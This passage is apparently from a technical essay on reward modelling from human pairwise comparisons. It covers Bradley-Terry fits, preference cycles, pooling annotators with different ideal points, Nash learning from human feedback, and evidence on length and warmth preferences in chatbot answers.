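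The two sides disagree less than it seems, since most people in these experiments were consistent with transitive preferences and the clearest cycles came from lotteries built to produce them. Gambles are also a narrow basis for conclusions about how people judge soups or chatbot answers. *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice* (McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober, 2024) extended this kind of testing to 32 subject areas, including fine art and pizza toppings, but it tested the choice frequencies of a population, which can't show whether any one person has cyclic preferences. A changing ideal seems a more likely problem for a reward model than a true cycle, since a person's ideal can change just because they are in a hurry.

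### Adding log-odds around a loop

Two papers from 2026 analyze what happens when developers fit Bradley-Terry to such data anyway. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test for whether any set of scores can fit. Bradley-Terry scores exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Under Bradley-Terry, each log-odds is the difference between two scores, so the scores cancel around the loop.

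For the three answers, the sum is 0.16 + 2.43 − 0.48 = 2.11. For the adviser and her three meeting places, it is three times the logarithm of 2, or 2.08. The two sums are nearly equal, but only the adviser's majorities form a cycle, so a nonzero sum is not evidence of cyclical preferences.

A failed test rules out only a scalar reward with a logistic link, so Xing goes too far in describing it as showing that no scalar reward can represent the data. Suppose three items have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and people choose according to Thurstone's normal curve. The log-odds are then about 1.67 for each neighbouring pair and 3.76 for the outer pair, so the log-odds around the loop add up to −0.42 instead of zero, even though each item has a single score. A failure of strong stochastic transitivity, like the one in the length example, is more serious because it rules out a single score under every increasing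 link function.

Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of their weighted sum of squares. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker if ties count as half a win for each side, with a p-value of 0.06. The votes also combine many users and prompts, so they don't show that any individual violates Bradley-Terry.

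The best Bradley-Terry scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote compared with a perfect fit to the same frequencies, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. A vote can carry at most one bit, so a single score loses very little when ranking language models by overall popularity. A reward model has a harder task because it has to compare individual answers, and Xing's figures don't measure the loss on that task.

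### What a Bradley-Terry fit converges to

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as minimising the average KL divergence from the real choice probabilities to the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores reproduces the real probabilities, a sufficiently flexible model will learn those scores given enough data. Otherwise the model converges to the closest fit, which depends on which pairs the developer collected.

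In the length example, suppose the developer collects an unlimited number of choices, split equally among the three pairs. The best-fitting scores are 1.04 for A, 1.37 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Actual frequency | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 54% | 42% |
| B over C | 92% | 80% |
| A over C | 62% | 74% |

The fit ranks B first, although the person usually prefers A to both B and C, and A is closer to their average ideal. When all pairs appear equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks items by their total wins, and B wins easily against C, its slightly longer near-copy. If the developer never compares B with C, the fit reproduces the other two frequencies exactly and ranks A first. A developer could therefore change which length the reward model scores highest by adding or removing comparisons between two answers that are both too long.

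Xing shows that a similar reversal can have a different cause. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the real difference in value times an attention factor, plus any bias toward one option. People may notice a small difference that is easy to see and miss a large one that takes effort to notice, such as a subtle factual error. In one example, three items are worth 2, 1 and 0, and people usually choose correctly in every pair but attend far more closely when comparing the items worth 1 and 0. As a result, Bradley-Terry again ranks the middle item first.

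The wandering ideal point model has nearly the same form, but it replaces attention with the inverse of the distance between the items, and the logistic curve with the normal curve. A developer therefore can't tell from choice frequencies alone whether people were distracted or wanted different things at different times. Xing proves more generally that many combinations of value, attention and bias produce exactly the same frequencies, so a developer can't distinguish them by collecting more votes or using a larger network.

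Response times might help show how large the difference between two options is. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice indicated the direction of the difference but almost nothing about its size, while the response time carried some information about size. But a judgment about angles has a correct answer, so it isn't clear how far this applies to preferences between long texts.

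A good fit can also be misleading. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry fits perfectly whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate distributions. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning distribution to its probability under the losing one. Developers can meet this condition by taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. The fit would then be perfect whatever shape people's real preferences have, because the scores would describe the two language models.

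### General preference models

Some AI researchers replace the single score with a *general preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer one response to the other. This probability need not come from two separate scores. The most direct version is a network that processes both responses together, but it requires a lot of computation. Ranking 64 responses to one prompt by comparing every pair means running the network 2,016 times, or 4,032 times if the order of presentation matters.

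A cheaper version gives each response a vector and computes the preference from the two vectors. With two numbers per response, (u, w), the log-odds of preferring response i to response j are

$$s(i,j)=u_i w_j-w_i u_j$$

Swapping the responses changes the sign, so the two probabilities add up to one. If w is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to the difference between two scores, which is Bradley-Terry. Letting w vary makes cycles possible. Three vectors of length 0.89, pointing 120 degrees apart, reproduce the adviser's choices. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (5.06, 0.16) for B and (0, 0.48) for C reproduce the frequencies in the length example. The network runs only once per response, so 64 responses need 64 runs, and the remaining arithmetic is trivial.

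With more responses, the vectors need more numbers, and the model adds up several terms of the same kind. Vectors with as many numbers as there are responses can reproduce any set of log-odds. Such a flexible model can fit noise as easily as preferences, and it no longer measures how good a response is on its own. The coordinates aren't attributes, so nobody could read an ideal length off them. The wandering ideal point model is much more restrictive, since it can't produce majority cycles, but its parameters describe what the person wants and how much that varies.

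On the Chatbot Arena data, a general preference model could improve on Bradley-Terry by at most the 0.0034 bits per vote that Xing measured. Such a model would need a much larger improvement on individual responses to justify its extra parameters.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Without a score for each response, developers can't use the standard objective of maximising average reward. *Nash learning from human feedback* replaces it with a game between two policies. Each policy generates a response to the same prompt, and the preference model estimates which response people would prefer. The aim is to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists if policies can choose responses at random. When both players use it, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither can do better by changing strategy.

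If people usually prefer one response to each alternative, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. In the length example, it always writes A, the 150-word answer. A policy trained on the Bradley-Terry scores above, with no KL penalty, would always write B, the 260-word answer, even though the choices came from the same person.

When preferences cycle, the equilibrium policy mixes responses. For the adviser, it would propose each meeting place a third of the time. If somebody choosing between any two of Butler and Pogrebna's three lotteries picked each one as often as it pays more than the other, the policy would offer X and Z three sevenths of the time each and Y one seventh.

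Training such a policy is harder than maximising a fixed reward because a response's value depends on the opponent's response, and the opponent changes during training. Two policies that each learn to beat the other's latest version can cycle forever, so developers need algorithms that average over earlier versions or keep the policy near a reference. They also have to generate at least two responses for each comparison and run the preference model on them.

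A Nash equilibrium may also be the wrong goal when the choice frequencies come from an ideal that changes. The mixed policy would send the adviser to her nearest meeting place only a third of the time. Someone who knew the day of the week could give each place a single score, its closeness to her classroom that day, and pick the nearest one every time. Similarly, if a person's ideal length depends on whether they are in a hurry, a scalar reward model given that information can predict their choices better than a general preference model without it.

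## Combining people with different ideal points

A group of people with different fixed ideals can produce the same choice frequencies as one person whose ideal changes from day to day. But with a group, a developer has to decide how much each person's preferences should count. Pooling everyone's choices sets these weights without anyone choosing a rule.

### Two groups and one score

Suppose half of a chatbot's users want casual answers and half want formal ones. On a scale of formality, the casual group's ideal is 0 and the formal group's is 10. Everyone picks the answer closer to their ideal, so given any two answers between 0 and 10, the casual group picks the less formal one and the formal group picks the other. Users split 50/50 on every pair, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled choices gives every answer in this range the same score.

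If utility is minus the squared distance from the ideal, average utility is not flat. It is −50 at 0 and at 10, and −25 at 5. In general, if n people have ideals a₁, …, aₙ with mean ā,

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x-a_i\rVert^2=-\lVert x-\bar a\rVert^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lVert a_i-\bar a\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every item, so the average of these utilities is also quadratic and peaks at the mean ideal point. This holds for any number of attributes if everyone measures distance the same way.

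Now suppose that 60% of users want a formality of 0 and 40% want 10. The less formal answer wins every comparison by 60 to 40. If the developer compares answers at 0, 5 and 10 equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.54, 0.27 and 0, so the pooled score is highest at the majority's ideal and falls steadily as formality increases. Average quadratic utility instead peaks at the mean ideal of 4, where it is −24, compared with −40 at 0.

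Utility may not be quadratic. Somebody who wants a casual answer may find an answer at 5 almost as unsuitable as one at 10. Suppose utility falls and then levels off with distance d from the ideal, following exp(−d²/8), a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. With equal groups, average utility is about 0.50 at either ideal but only 0.04 at 5, so it has two peaks. They would merge into one only if the standard deviation were at least 5. The table compares three utility shapes.

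| How utility falls with distance | Best level, 50/50 | Best level, 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of the distance | 5 | 4 |
| In proportion to the distance | anywhere from 0 to 10 | 0 |
| Steeply, then levelling off | 0 or 10 | 0 |

People always pick the closer answer, so they make identical choices in all three cases. No number of such choices could reveal which level has the highest average utility.

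The average can be easier to recover when annotators sometimes pick the option they like less. Suppose they choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with a utility of minus 0.01 times the squared distance from their ideal point. The casual group picks 0 over 5 in 56% of comparisons, and the formal group picks 5 over 0 in 68%, because the difference in utility is larger for them. Overall, 5 wins 56% of the votes. If everyone's utilities were 100 times larger, such mistakes would almost disappear, and the share of votes for 5 would exceed one half by only about seven in a trillion.

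### What a pooled score measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing. They prove that even with hidden context, Bradley-Terry still ranks items by total wins if all pairs appear equally often. This is the same as ranking by *Borda count*, the average probability that an item beats another, which is named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking.

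An equivalent way to compute the Borda count is to replace each person's utility for an item with the item's percentile in that person's ranking, then average across people. If the answers are spread evenly between 0 and 10, an answer at 2 is at the 80th percentile for the casual group and the 20th for the formal group. The average is 50 for this answer and every other.

Percentiles don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. For a minority, this information may determine whether they can afford college. Leaving the grants out has the higher Borda count, even though mentioning them has the higher average utility.

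The two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across items and a mild technical condition holds. When people have different ideal points, their deviations aren't independent, because somebody who likes one casual answer more than average will probably like other casual answers more than average too.

Pooling can favour a compromise over an extreme. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example with three equal groups judging summaries. The first group values short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, the second at 4, 1 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. The short and long summaries have the highest average utility, at 1.33 each, but the medium one has the highest Borda count. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, however, the medium summary beats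 each of the others only 50.3% of the time, so the pooled scores are almost equal.

The Borda count also depends on which items the developer includes. In the 50/50 population, suppose the answers range evenly from −5 to 15 instead of from 0 to 10. Answers at 0 and 10 then win 62.5% of their comparisons and an answer at 5 wins only 50%, so the score is no longer flat but peaks at 0 and 10. With answers from −10 to 20, it is flat again between 0 and 10. In a three-response example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

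They also look for the problem in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people with neither affiliation valued each of the four possible answers. The answer indicating the second-lowest likelihood had the highest Borda count, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared changed the Borda winner. These results depend on the choice model they used to infer rewards from the survey. Because they selected the question, the example doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

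Annotators can also influence a Borda count by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Someone who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can vote for C over B, even if they prefer B to C.

### What anonymous choices can't identify

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that a 50/50 split fits three explanations equally well. People may choose at random, they may belong to two camps with fixed opposite preferences, or they may all be indifferent and choose only because the form requires an answer. The table shows what we would learn from other questions in each case.

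| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer when asked again | People choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced indifference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices give a developer only the first column of percentages. To tell all three explanations apart, the developer has to ask some people the same question twice and let some say they have no preference.

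Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. It assumes that a person's two answers about the same pair are independent once their stable preference is fixed, so someone who remembers and repeats their first answer would seem to have a firm preference. Under their theorem, guaranteeing a 95% probability of classifying a pair correctly requires about 3,800 people to judge that pair twice, if the true values are at least 0.2 from the cut-offs. Far fewer people were enough in the simulations.

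Even if all the disagreement is persistent, the vote totals for each pair don't reveal the groups. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. B is the compromise in the first population, but half of the second population ranks it first and the other half ranks it last.

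An ideal-point model can sometimes distinguish such populations. If A, B and C lie in that order along one attribute, nobody can rank B last, so the second population is impossible. If people always pick the closer item, the share who choose the lower of two items equals the share of ideal points below the midpoint between the items. A researcher can therefore trace the whole distribution of ideal points by using many pairs with different midpoints, without knowing who gave which answer. In the two-group example, the split stays at 50/50 for every midpoint between 0 and 10, so nobody's ideal point lies in that range.

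The researcher has to know the relevant attribute and how people measure distance along it, and assume that people don't make mistakes. The recovered distribution of ideal points doesn't show how fast utility falls with distance, so it gives the mean ideal but doesn't show that this is the best level for the group.

### Estimating average utility

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover average utility by changing the loss used to fit the reward model. Their loss depends only on whether the response with the higher score won, not on the size of the score gap. They prove that this ranks responses by average utility if, for any two responses, the strength of people's preference for one over the other is distributed symmetrically around its average, as in a normal distribution.

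When people in the 60/40 population compare answers at 0 and 4, the casual 60% prefer 0 by 16 units of squared distance and the formal 40% prefer 4 by 64. The average favours 4, but the majority picks 0, and so does the sign estimator. The sign estimator can also fail on a kind of example that Aouad and colleagues use to criticise standard reward models. Suppose 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer the other by 10. The minority's option has the higher average utility. But even when some people mistakenly vote for the option they like less, the majority's option gets 51% of the votes, so both the sign estimator and a standard reward model choose it.

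To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini simulate the preferences of 200 people from their answers to a long survey. They then fitted a linear utility to each simulated person's choices and treated the average as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63° for the standard method and 41° for the sign estimator. The standard method put 12 or 13% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. These preferences were not perfectly symmetric, so the method doesn't seem to need exact symmetry. But 41° is still a large error, and the simulated people were fairly similar: their choice probabilities differed by 10 percentage points on average. According to the theory, halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons.

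Response times could provide the missing information about strength of preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a boundary favouring one. The person tends to decide sooner when the difference in utility is larger. Without the response times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

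When people compare 0 and 4, the difference in utility is four times as large for the formal group as for the casual group, so the formal group should usually decide faster. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by a function of how long it took, and prove that the weighted choices average out to the mean difference in utility. Their method could therefore favour 4 even though most people vote for 0, and it needs only one choice from each person.

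The proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. If some people are hasty, their preferences will look too strong. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between money now and more money later. The cosine similarity between the estimated and target preferences was about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley-Terry, or an error of about 4 degrees instead of 6 or 7. Bradley-Terry was already accurate enough to leave little room for improvement. They did not test the method on AI responses, where an 800-word answer takes longer to read than a 50-word one regardless of the reader's opinion of it. The model can include a separate reading time, but developers would have to estimate it.

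Echenique and colleagues also cite a result by Gölz and others that a developer who relies on people's choices alone may achieve only a fraction of the best possible average utility, even with unlimited data. In the worst case, the ratio of the best possible average utility to the achieved one grows roughly in proportion to how consistently people choose what they prefer.

Knowing which choices came from the same person also helps. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from each annotator are enough for an approximate correction to Direct Preference Optimization. An exact correction within that approach needs a judgment from every type of user on every pair, and can use only the pairs on which all types agree. They conclude that developers who want to use all the data should train separate reward models for different people, despite the cost.

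### Modelling the disagreement

In *distributional preference learning*, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, for example by predicting a mean and a variance. The predicted probability that response A is preferred to response B is the probability that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's.

They tried this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model was not given the criterion used for each comparison. The responses accounted for 53% of the variation in its scores, compared with 89% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness data. The lower figure for the combined data indicated that the model was missing relevant information.

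The distributions can also be used to make a reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model preferred it for 32.1% when they used its average score, but for only 13.4% when they used the 1st percentile of each response's distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with both scoring methods, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%.

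In the formality example, scores should vary widely between people for answers at 0 and 10, and not at all for an answer at 5. A cautious developer who knew this could choose 5. But if every pair splits 50/50, the choices don't determine the variances, because a model that gives all responses the same mean fits perfectly whatever their variances are.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward functions, each with a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. For the 60/40 population, a set of two functions is perfectly calibrated if the one with weight 0.6 peaks at 0 and the one with weight 0.4 peaks at 10.

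Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needed to bring the average squared error down to ε is of order 1/ε, regardless of the number of people. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so they add one reward model at a time and train each on the remaining error. On four data sets, two to four models together had a lower error than any single reward function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six models.

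That comparison is less impressive than it sounds because it assumes a single function predicts a unanimous vote on every pair, whereas a Bradley-Terry model can predict a split vote. For the 50/50 population, it would predict every share correctly, although its flat score describes nobody's preferences. A low error therefore doesn't show that a model has found the real groups. The method also needs several judgments of each pair. The four data sets averaged between 3.5 and 10 per pair, and one used scores from other models instead of human judgments.

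A set of functions can be perfectly calibrated on pairs and still misrepresent people's favourites. If half of the population ranks A, B, C and half ranks C, B, A, nobody likes B best. But a calibrated set could contain one function that ranks B, A, C and another that ranks C, A, B, and a chatbot that sampled from this set could give answer B half the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and suggest asking people to rank more than two responses or pick the best of several.

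### Majority votes with one attribute and with two

Majority voting doesn't require measuring how much people care, and it works well with one attribute. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that if preferences are single-peaked, the median ideal beats or ties every other level in a majority vote. If the other level is below the median, everyone whose ideal is at or above the median prefers the median, and they make up at least half of the population. This is true however quickly each person's utility falls, even if it falls faster on one side of their ideal than on the other. In the 60/40 population, the median ideal is 0.

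A pooled Bradley-Terry score also peaks at the median if everyone judges by distance and the items are evenly spread and extend far beyond everyone's ideals, because an item's percentile in each person's ranking then falls in proportion to its distance from that person's ideal. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, describe another way to get the majority's choice. If developers train a Bradley-Terry model on the majority's choice for each pair instead of the individual votes, the model gives the highest score to the response that beats every other response, if one exists.

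Xiao and colleagues argue that this helps explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback works well in practice, since most data sets have only one label per pair, and that label is automatically the majority. But the label comes from one person, and in the 60/40 population a randomly chosen person disagrees with the majority 40% of the time. The response that wins all its recorded comparisons may therefore not be the one most people prefer.

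With two attributes, usually no point beats all others. In 1967 the economist Charles Plott showed that an unbeatable point generally requires a special symmetry. With an odd number of people, for example, one person's ideal may lie at that point while the other people's ideals form pairs in exactly opposite directions from it. A small change in one person's ideal can break this symmetry.

Suppose three people have ideal points on a circle of radius 1, at 90, 210 and 330 degrees. They vote on three answers that each lie 0.5 from the circle's center, P at 110 degrees, Q at 230 and R at 350. The table shows each person's distance from each answer.

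| Person's ideal | P | Q | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.56 | 1.42 | 1.19 | P, R, Q |
| 210° | 1.19 | 0.56 | 1.42 | Q, P, R |
| 330° | 1.42 | 1.19 | 0.56 | R, Q, P |

Two of the three people prefer Q to P, two prefer R to Q, and two prefer P to R. The majority's choices form a cycle, like the adviser's choices of meeting place, even though each person's ranking is consistent. Each answer wins half of its votes overall, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled votes gives all three answers the same score.

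The centre of the circle is the mean ideal, and it beats each of the three answers by two votes to one. But it loses to the point halfway between any two ideals, because that point is 0.87 from both and the centre is 1 from both. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when people judge by distance and no point is unbeatable, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other.

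Here, three majority votes are enough to make everyone worse off. With the centre at (0, 0) and the ideal at 90 degrees at (0, 1), a point just short of (−0.87, 0.5) beats the centre by two votes to one. A point near (−0.87, −1.5) beats that point by the same margin, and is in turn beaten, again two to one, by a point near (2.6, 0.5). The last point is about 2.6, 3.6 and 2.0 from the three ideals, while the centre is 1 from each. In principle, a developer could follow such a path by releasing each new version of a chatbot because most people preferred it to the previous one.

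Somebody would have to choose the alternatives carefully to get that far, and three people are an extreme case. Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that if there were many people with evenly spread ideal points, cycles would mostly involve options close to the centre. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. Both can be true, because a cycle may involve only responses that people like about equally.

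### Choosing one compromise

Shirali and colleagues accept that a deployed system needs a single compromise policy when it can't tell what type of user it has, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. These are good reasons to train one policy, but they don't justify using a pooled Bradley-Terry score to choose it.

For the 60/40 population, the median is 0, the mean is 4, and the level that minimises the largest distance from anyone's ideal is 5. The median follows the majority, and people in the casual group can't move it by exaggerating. The mean takes the minority into account, but someone who wants 0 can pull it down by claiming to want −20. Choosing 5 protects whoever is worst off but ignores the sizes of the groups. Pooling doesn't commit a developer to any of these rules, because the peak of the pooled score can change with which items annotators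 compare.

Shirali and colleagues favour average reward partly because comparisons leave the zero point of each person's reward unknown, and moving it could change who counts as worst off. This is a good objection to prioritising the worst off when a developer has only rewards inferred from choices. With an ideal-point model, the developer could protect the worst off by setting each person's utility to zero at their ideal, but would have to assume that people are equally satisfied when they get exactly what they want.

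A developer who needs a single policy still has reason to keep the record of who chose what, because it lets them estimate each person's preferences and compare several compromises. There is often little need to compromise on length and formality, since users can say what they want and a personalised reward model can learn it from their choices.

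## Turning points in neural and multi-attribute reward models

If everyone who judges answers about the wine stain wants about 200 words, pooling their choices does no harm, but a reward model still has to learn that an answer can be too long. Whether it learns this depends on its internal features and on which lengths the annotators compared.

### How a single output can have a peak

With a linear head, any peak in the reward has to come from the features below it. Let ℓ be length in hundreds of words. Suppose one feature equals ℓ and another equals max(0, ℓ − 2), which stays at zero up to 200 words and then rises. Many neural networks consist largely of pieces like this, known as *rectified linear units*. With weights of 1 and −2, the reward is

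$$r(\ell)=\ell-2\max(0,\ell-2)$$

This gives a reward of 0.5 for 50 words, 2 for 200 and −4 for 800. The reward is lower at 800 words than at 200, even though neither feature falls as the answer gets longer. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function of length over a limited range, so a reward model with only one output can still represent a turning point.

A linear head can't produce a peak if every feature is linear in length. Suppose annotators compare answers of 100, 200 and 400 words equally often, and their utility is minus the squared distance from 200 words, measured in hundreds of words. They pick the 200-word answer over the 100-word one 73% of the time. But the best-fitting straight line slopes downwards because the 400-word answer is far too long, so it predicts that they pick the 100-word answer 69% of the time. A developer who trains only the head and freezes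 the rest of the network could have this problem. Training the whole network lets it learn a feature that curves with length.

### Training data that stop short of the peak

Suppose the same annotators see only answers of 50, 100 and 150 words. The table compares the annotators' true utility with the scores of two networks. In each case, the 50-word answer is set to zero.

| Length in words | In the training data | True utility | Network that keeps rising | Network that levels off |
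|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | yes | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 150 | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 200 | no | 2.25 | 2.75 | 2 |
| 400 | no | −1.75 | 5.75 | 2 |
| 800 | no | −33.75 | 11.75 | 2 |

Both networks reproduce every choice probability in the training data, so they have the same loss, and more comparisons of the same three lengths would not distinguish them. The data contain weak evidence of a peak, because the second 50 words add less than the first. With the assumption of a parabola, one could calculate that the best length is 200 words, but a neural network has no such assumption built in. If the annotators never made mistakes, the longer answer would win every time, and this evidence would disappear too.

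Outside the range of its training data, the output of a finite network of rectified linear units eventually follows a straight line that rises, falls or stays level. Language models also contain other components, so it is harder to predict how a reward model built from one will score responses whose lengths fall outside that range.

Adding 400-word answers would show that there is a turning point, since the annotators pick 150 words over 400 about 98% of the time, but it would not show exactly where. If utility has a single peak, these four lengths place it between 100 and 400 words, and a network that joined the four scores with straight lines would put it at 150. Answers of 200 and 250 words would narrow the range, but the annotators choose almost at random between lengths near the peak. They pick 200 words over 150 only 56% of the time, so distinguishing this from a tie takes about 250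 comparisons.

Developers often discard comparisons of this kind. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked several annotators how strongly they preferred one response to another, and excluded the 22% of pairs where the average rounded to zero. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept only pairs in which one response was clearly better. This filter and a limit on input length cut about 40,000 comparisons to 21,000. Near-ties are noisy, which is a good reason to exclude them. But if responses differ mainly in length, these filters remove the comparisons that would locate the peak most precisely.

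### Evidence on the length of AI responses

People usually rate longer responses higher. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a data set from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation higher in log length scored 5.56 points higher, holding other measured features constant. When people later compared two responses from the same model, the same increase in length went with only 1.84 more points.

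Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line, so their correlation with length can't reveal a turning point. The median response was also only 57 words long, so people who wanted 200 words would mostly have seen answers that were too short, and would have rated the longer ones higher.

Participants' written comments are more suggestive. Chen and colleagues detected at least one request for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and at least one for shorter answers from 7%, although their method missed most such requests. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. These requests resemble answers on a just-about-right scale, and they show that responses could be too short or too long. They don't show that any one person has a turning point, because some people might always want longer answers and others always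 shorter ones.

Language models acting as judges also favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in rank and 0.59 points in rubric score. For one set of longer consultations, the gain reached three places. The analysis estimates a single effect per doubling, so it would also miss any length beyond which ratings fall, and it measures language models' preferences rather than people's.

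Length is hard to separate from quality because a shorter version of an answer usually leaves something out. In 99.3% of the human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one constructed to be better. People picked the one constructed to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. The researchers then regenerated outputs with a requested word count to reverse the difference in length, and asked annotators to judge the pairs again. They concluded that even this could not separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance.

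*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did find an advantage for medium-length responses, but in how accurately people judged them. In the study, 24 people judged whether explanations written by a language model were correct. When an explanation was wrong, the estimated chance of noticing was 25% for short explanations, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and only seven of the 15 explanations contained errors, so each estimate comes from two or three questions that may have differed in difficulty. The explanations also ranged only from 42 to 150 words.

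The best length for accuracy may not be the length people like. Friedman and colleagues cite an experiment on note-taking in which people preferred more help from an AI system but did better on a test after a moderate amount. A reward model trained on such preferences would learn to give higher scores to more help.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer simple explanations for simple events and accept complex ones only when the event calls for it. This suggests that the turning point depends on the question. An ideal length is a reasonable assumption, but researchers have not tested it directly. There appears to be no published experiment that gives people chatbot answers with the same content at several lengths and finds that their preference rises and then falls.

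Many developers instead treat the effect of length as a bias to remove. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model, fits a small network that predicts the reward from length alone, and uses the prediction to correct the reward. The small network can learn a curve, so it could show that the reward peaks at a moderate length. Subtracting the whole curve would then remove a real preference for that length along with the bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports signs of overcorrection in reward models that had already been trained to have no length bias.

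### A measured turning point for warmth

The clearest evidence of a turning point comes from varying how hard a chatbot tries to form a relationship with its user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers add to a language model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They multiplied the vector by one of five values from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to +1, which made it very warm and social. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of these models for four weeks of short weekday conversations.

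After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was. Both ratings peaked at a multiplier of 0.5 and fell at 1. A separate test with 297 people found little loss of coherence as the multiplier rose, so bad writing probably doesn't explain the warmest model's lower ratings. Because the study tested only five multipliers, the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate that the median language model released in 2025 corresponds to a multiplier of 0.28.

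For helpfulness, however, the warm models scored only 0.22 points higher than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, a difference indistinguishable from zero. A reward model trained on helpfulness judgments might therefore show no turning point in warmth, while one trained on likeability judgments should show one. People found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Annotators who judge isolated responses would miss this change.

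Each participant used a single level of warmth, so the curve averages over different people and doesn't show how many individuals have a turning point. The steering vector also changed several attributes at once, including humour, displays of emotion, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience. People might welcome any amount of humour but dislike a chatbot that claims to have had a childhood.

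### Flattery, hedging, detail and humour

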